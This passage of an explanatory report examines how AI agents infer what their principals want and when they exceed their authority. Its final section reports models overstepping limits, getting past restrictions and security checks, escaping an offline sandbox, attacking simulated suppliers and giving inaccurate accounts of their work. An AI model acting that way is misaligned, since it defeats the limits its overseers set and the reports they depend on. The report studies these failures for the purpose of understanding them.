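GPT-5.2 had asked in 87% of Pu and colleagues' office runs, on tasks from the same simulated company, so how often an agent asks depends heavily on the set-up. *AM-Bench* (2026) traces much of the variation to the harness, the software that surrounds a model and connects it to its tools. Agents in one harness asked for information in 26.6% of runs on average, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the others. The choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model. The paper also estimates that answers would mainly help agents finish their tasks and would do little to stop them breaking constraints.

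Most of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent models on 100 tasks based on real freelance software jobs, each worth at least $4,000. An agent first interviewed a simulated client, then built the software with no further help. GPT-6 Astra did best, scoring 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, but its software passed every test on only 67 of the 100 jobs. The researchers had told the agents to ask about critical details, so the results show that a current model can learn a lot from a client when told to ask, but not that it would notice the gaps unprompted.

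### Predicting one person's choice

When an agent can't ask what its principal wants, it has to guess. The best evidence on how well a model can guess for one individual comes from "digital twins," models that are given a person's answers to a long survey and then predict her answers to new questions. In some ways this tests imaginative reconstruction better than Arbel and Hoffman's hidden contract terms do, because a respondent may never have thought about a question until she reads it, and her answer then shows what she would have said.

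A twin can predict a group's overall answers accurately and still be wrong about many of its members. Suppose 60 out of 100 customers would want a refund for a broken lamp and 40 would want a new lamp. A program that predicts 60 refunds and 40 replacements, but assigns them to customers at random, matches the group exactly and is right about only 52 customers on average. A program that predicts a refund for everyone is right about 60 customers, even though it gets the group's split badly wrong. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) warns that matching the averages doesn't establish that a model has preserved individual answers. Averages are enough for a company planning its stock of lamps, but an agent dealing with one customer has to predict what she would want.

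Several research groups use Twin-2K-500, a survey of about two thousand Americans. According to *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), a model receives each person's answers to 500 questions and predicts their answers to 88 others. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which reviews earlier results, puts accuracy for individuals at about 72%, or 88% when "normalised" to allow for people not always repeating their own answers. Dividing 72 by 88 implies that people repeated their own answers only about 82% of the time. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from respondents who had no settled answer, rather than from the model.

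The 72% is close to the 68% that relatives achieved when predicting patients' choices, though the questions were very different. Personal detail also improves accuracy less than one might expect. In another study that *Synthetic Personalities* reviews, twins given an interview and a survey reached a normalised accuracy of 86% on general social questions. Twins given only facts such as a person's age and sex reached 74%. Accuracy was only 66% in economic games, where people make choices about money that are closer to those an agent makes for its user.

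Reorganising what the model knows about a person doesn't help much either. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, sorted 100 people's survey answers into three categories, covering their background, how they make decisions and how they evaluate options. This raised accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points on two small models. A larger model might make better use of the profile, but the result gives little reason to expect that better-organised notes about the engineer would make a doubtful guess safe.

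A twin can also hand a question back. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), a twin answered survey questions for crowd workers when its confidence was above 75% and left the other 48.9% of questions to the workers. Its answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. That may be accurate enough for a survey, but one point can separate someone who doesn't mind from someone who mildly objects. The fixed threshold is a bigger problem for an agent, because some actions require more confidence than others. A 75% chance of being right is enough for choosing the wording of an advertisement, but the agent with the ninth database needed to be more than 99.9% sure.

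### Reading the same rule differently

A model given a written rule can still interpret it in different ways. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm through inaction. Passengers had told the model that a deadly virus was spreading and that the government had ordered everyone to stay where they were. When a couple asked to go down to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later let them out after deciding that keeping them there might do more harm than good.

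To see how often models disagree about a rule, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from a constitution Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. Five openly available models then judged whether a chatbot's replies in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, including a rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit," at least one model dissented in more than 85%.

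Some of this disagreement probably arises because the rule has little to do with the conversation. A soup recipe, for example, doesn't indicate any desire about humanity. One reader may conclude that the recipe breaks the rule, while another decides that the rule doesn't apply to recipes. Easterbrook wanted judges to ask first whether a statute applies at all. According to He et al., the usual methods for training models on written principles don't explicitly check whether a principle applies.

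They tried two remedies, both borrowed from law. One was to tell all five judges to read a rule in the same way. They tested twelve ways of reading on 5,000 conversations, using the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. One way was narrow and modelled on textualism, one was broad and modelled on purposivism, and ten were based on particular canons of construction. For each rule, the judges disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no guidance. But no single method worked for every rule, and only a few of the twelve helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

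Models given no instructions on how to read a rule tended to follow the broad reading when it conflicted with the narrow one. A developer who says nothing about interpretation may therefore get a mildly purposivist model by default. But the tendency varied from rule to rule, and most of the models read a rule against toxic and harmful replies narrowly.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger one judged conversations under each wording, using all twelve ways of reading. The researchers looked for wordings that reduced disagreement, which they measured by entropy. Entropy is 0 when all the readings give the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly between two. In one version, they also penalised the small model for proposing wordings far from the original text.

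The new wordings greatly reduced disagreement. One rule had said that a reply must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised rule says that a reply must not "promote or condone" them, and its average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. But the soup recipe clearly complies with the new rule and arguably breaks the old one, since it does nothing to oppose cruelty. The revision replaced a duty to oppose these things with a duty not to endorse them, and whoever wrote the original rule may have cared about the difference.

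He and colleagues accept that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent. Their procedure rewards agreement, so it could settle on a wording that every model misreads in the same way. Developers would then lose the disagreement that might have alerted them to the error. The rule's author needs to approve the new wordings, much as a legislature approves an amendment.

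### Wrong guesses and ignored limits

An agent may exceed its authority because it guesses wrongly about what its principal would allow, or because it ignores a limit it understands. Better imaginative reconstruction would help the agent guess correctly but do little to stop it from ignoring limits.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, wrote 648 tasks in which an agent could do the job within its authority or take a tempting shortcut outside it. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run finished the job without overstepping, so the limits rarely made the work impossible. When agents did overstep, they mostly collected more data than they were entitled to, early in the task. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents exceeded their authority in 23.5% of cases under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% when someone had planted malicious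 instructions. The paper suggests that safety training may teach models to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within their authority. An agent with that training might be wary of an attacker's message but see no harm in opening a folder without permission.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave it a public challenge, to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. Under the challenge's own instructions, participants post their results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model found a significant improvement and posted it on GitHub after spending an hour getting past restrictions that should have blocked outside access. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other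 participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

Judging by the record, the model disregarded a clear limit. The word "only" left no gap for it to fill. The two sets of instructions conflicted, so the model might have guessed wrongly about which to follow. It might also have forgotten the limit, because OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. But neither explanation accounts for the hour it spent getting past a barrier.

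In a second, even plainer case from the same account, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions while working on a problem. When a security check blocked it, it found a way round the check and told the user it was doing so. Whoever set the problem presumably wanted it solved, but the model understood that the block was a refusal.

OpenAI paused access to the model, improved its training and added a system that monitors a whole run instead of single actions and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new system missed only minor misbehaviour. In one run, the model couldn't find something it had been using, so it began to look through other machines and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to its user's colleagues. In another, its programs had stalled and it tried to shut down every program it could on that machine, but the command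 failed. OpenAI mentions no order against either action. Both look more like mistaken guesses about implicit permission, and the second resembles deleting all nine databases because the login allows it.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations before its release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model carried out an unsanctioned attack on simulated software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests it attacked even after being told that anything not listed was out of bounds. It sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its scope but went ahead because it thought the action was harmless or not expressly forbidden. In those runs the model disregarded a clear limit, and its second reason contradicted the instruction, which forbade everything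 not listed. The institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that the model may have behaved differently if it recognised the simulation.

There is much less evidence about its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation." Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. Neither report gives the model's instructions, so we can't tell whether it guessed wrongly or ignored a limit. OpenAI also found that the model gave inaccurate accounts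 of what it had done. This makes any overstep worse, because the engineer can correct a bad guess at breakfast only if the agent tells her about it.

Mint also describes an incident on 20 September involving a different OpenAI model. An agent in training was supposed to work without the internet, but it got through a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The agent crossed a limit its developers had set, but Mint doesn't say whether anyone had told it about the limit, so this could be either kind of failure.

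GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in one respect, giving up less often when a task became difficult. Jain said OpenAI faces a trade-off here. Users want an agent that keeps going when a program crashes or a file is missing, but some obstacles are there because somebody decided the agent should stop.
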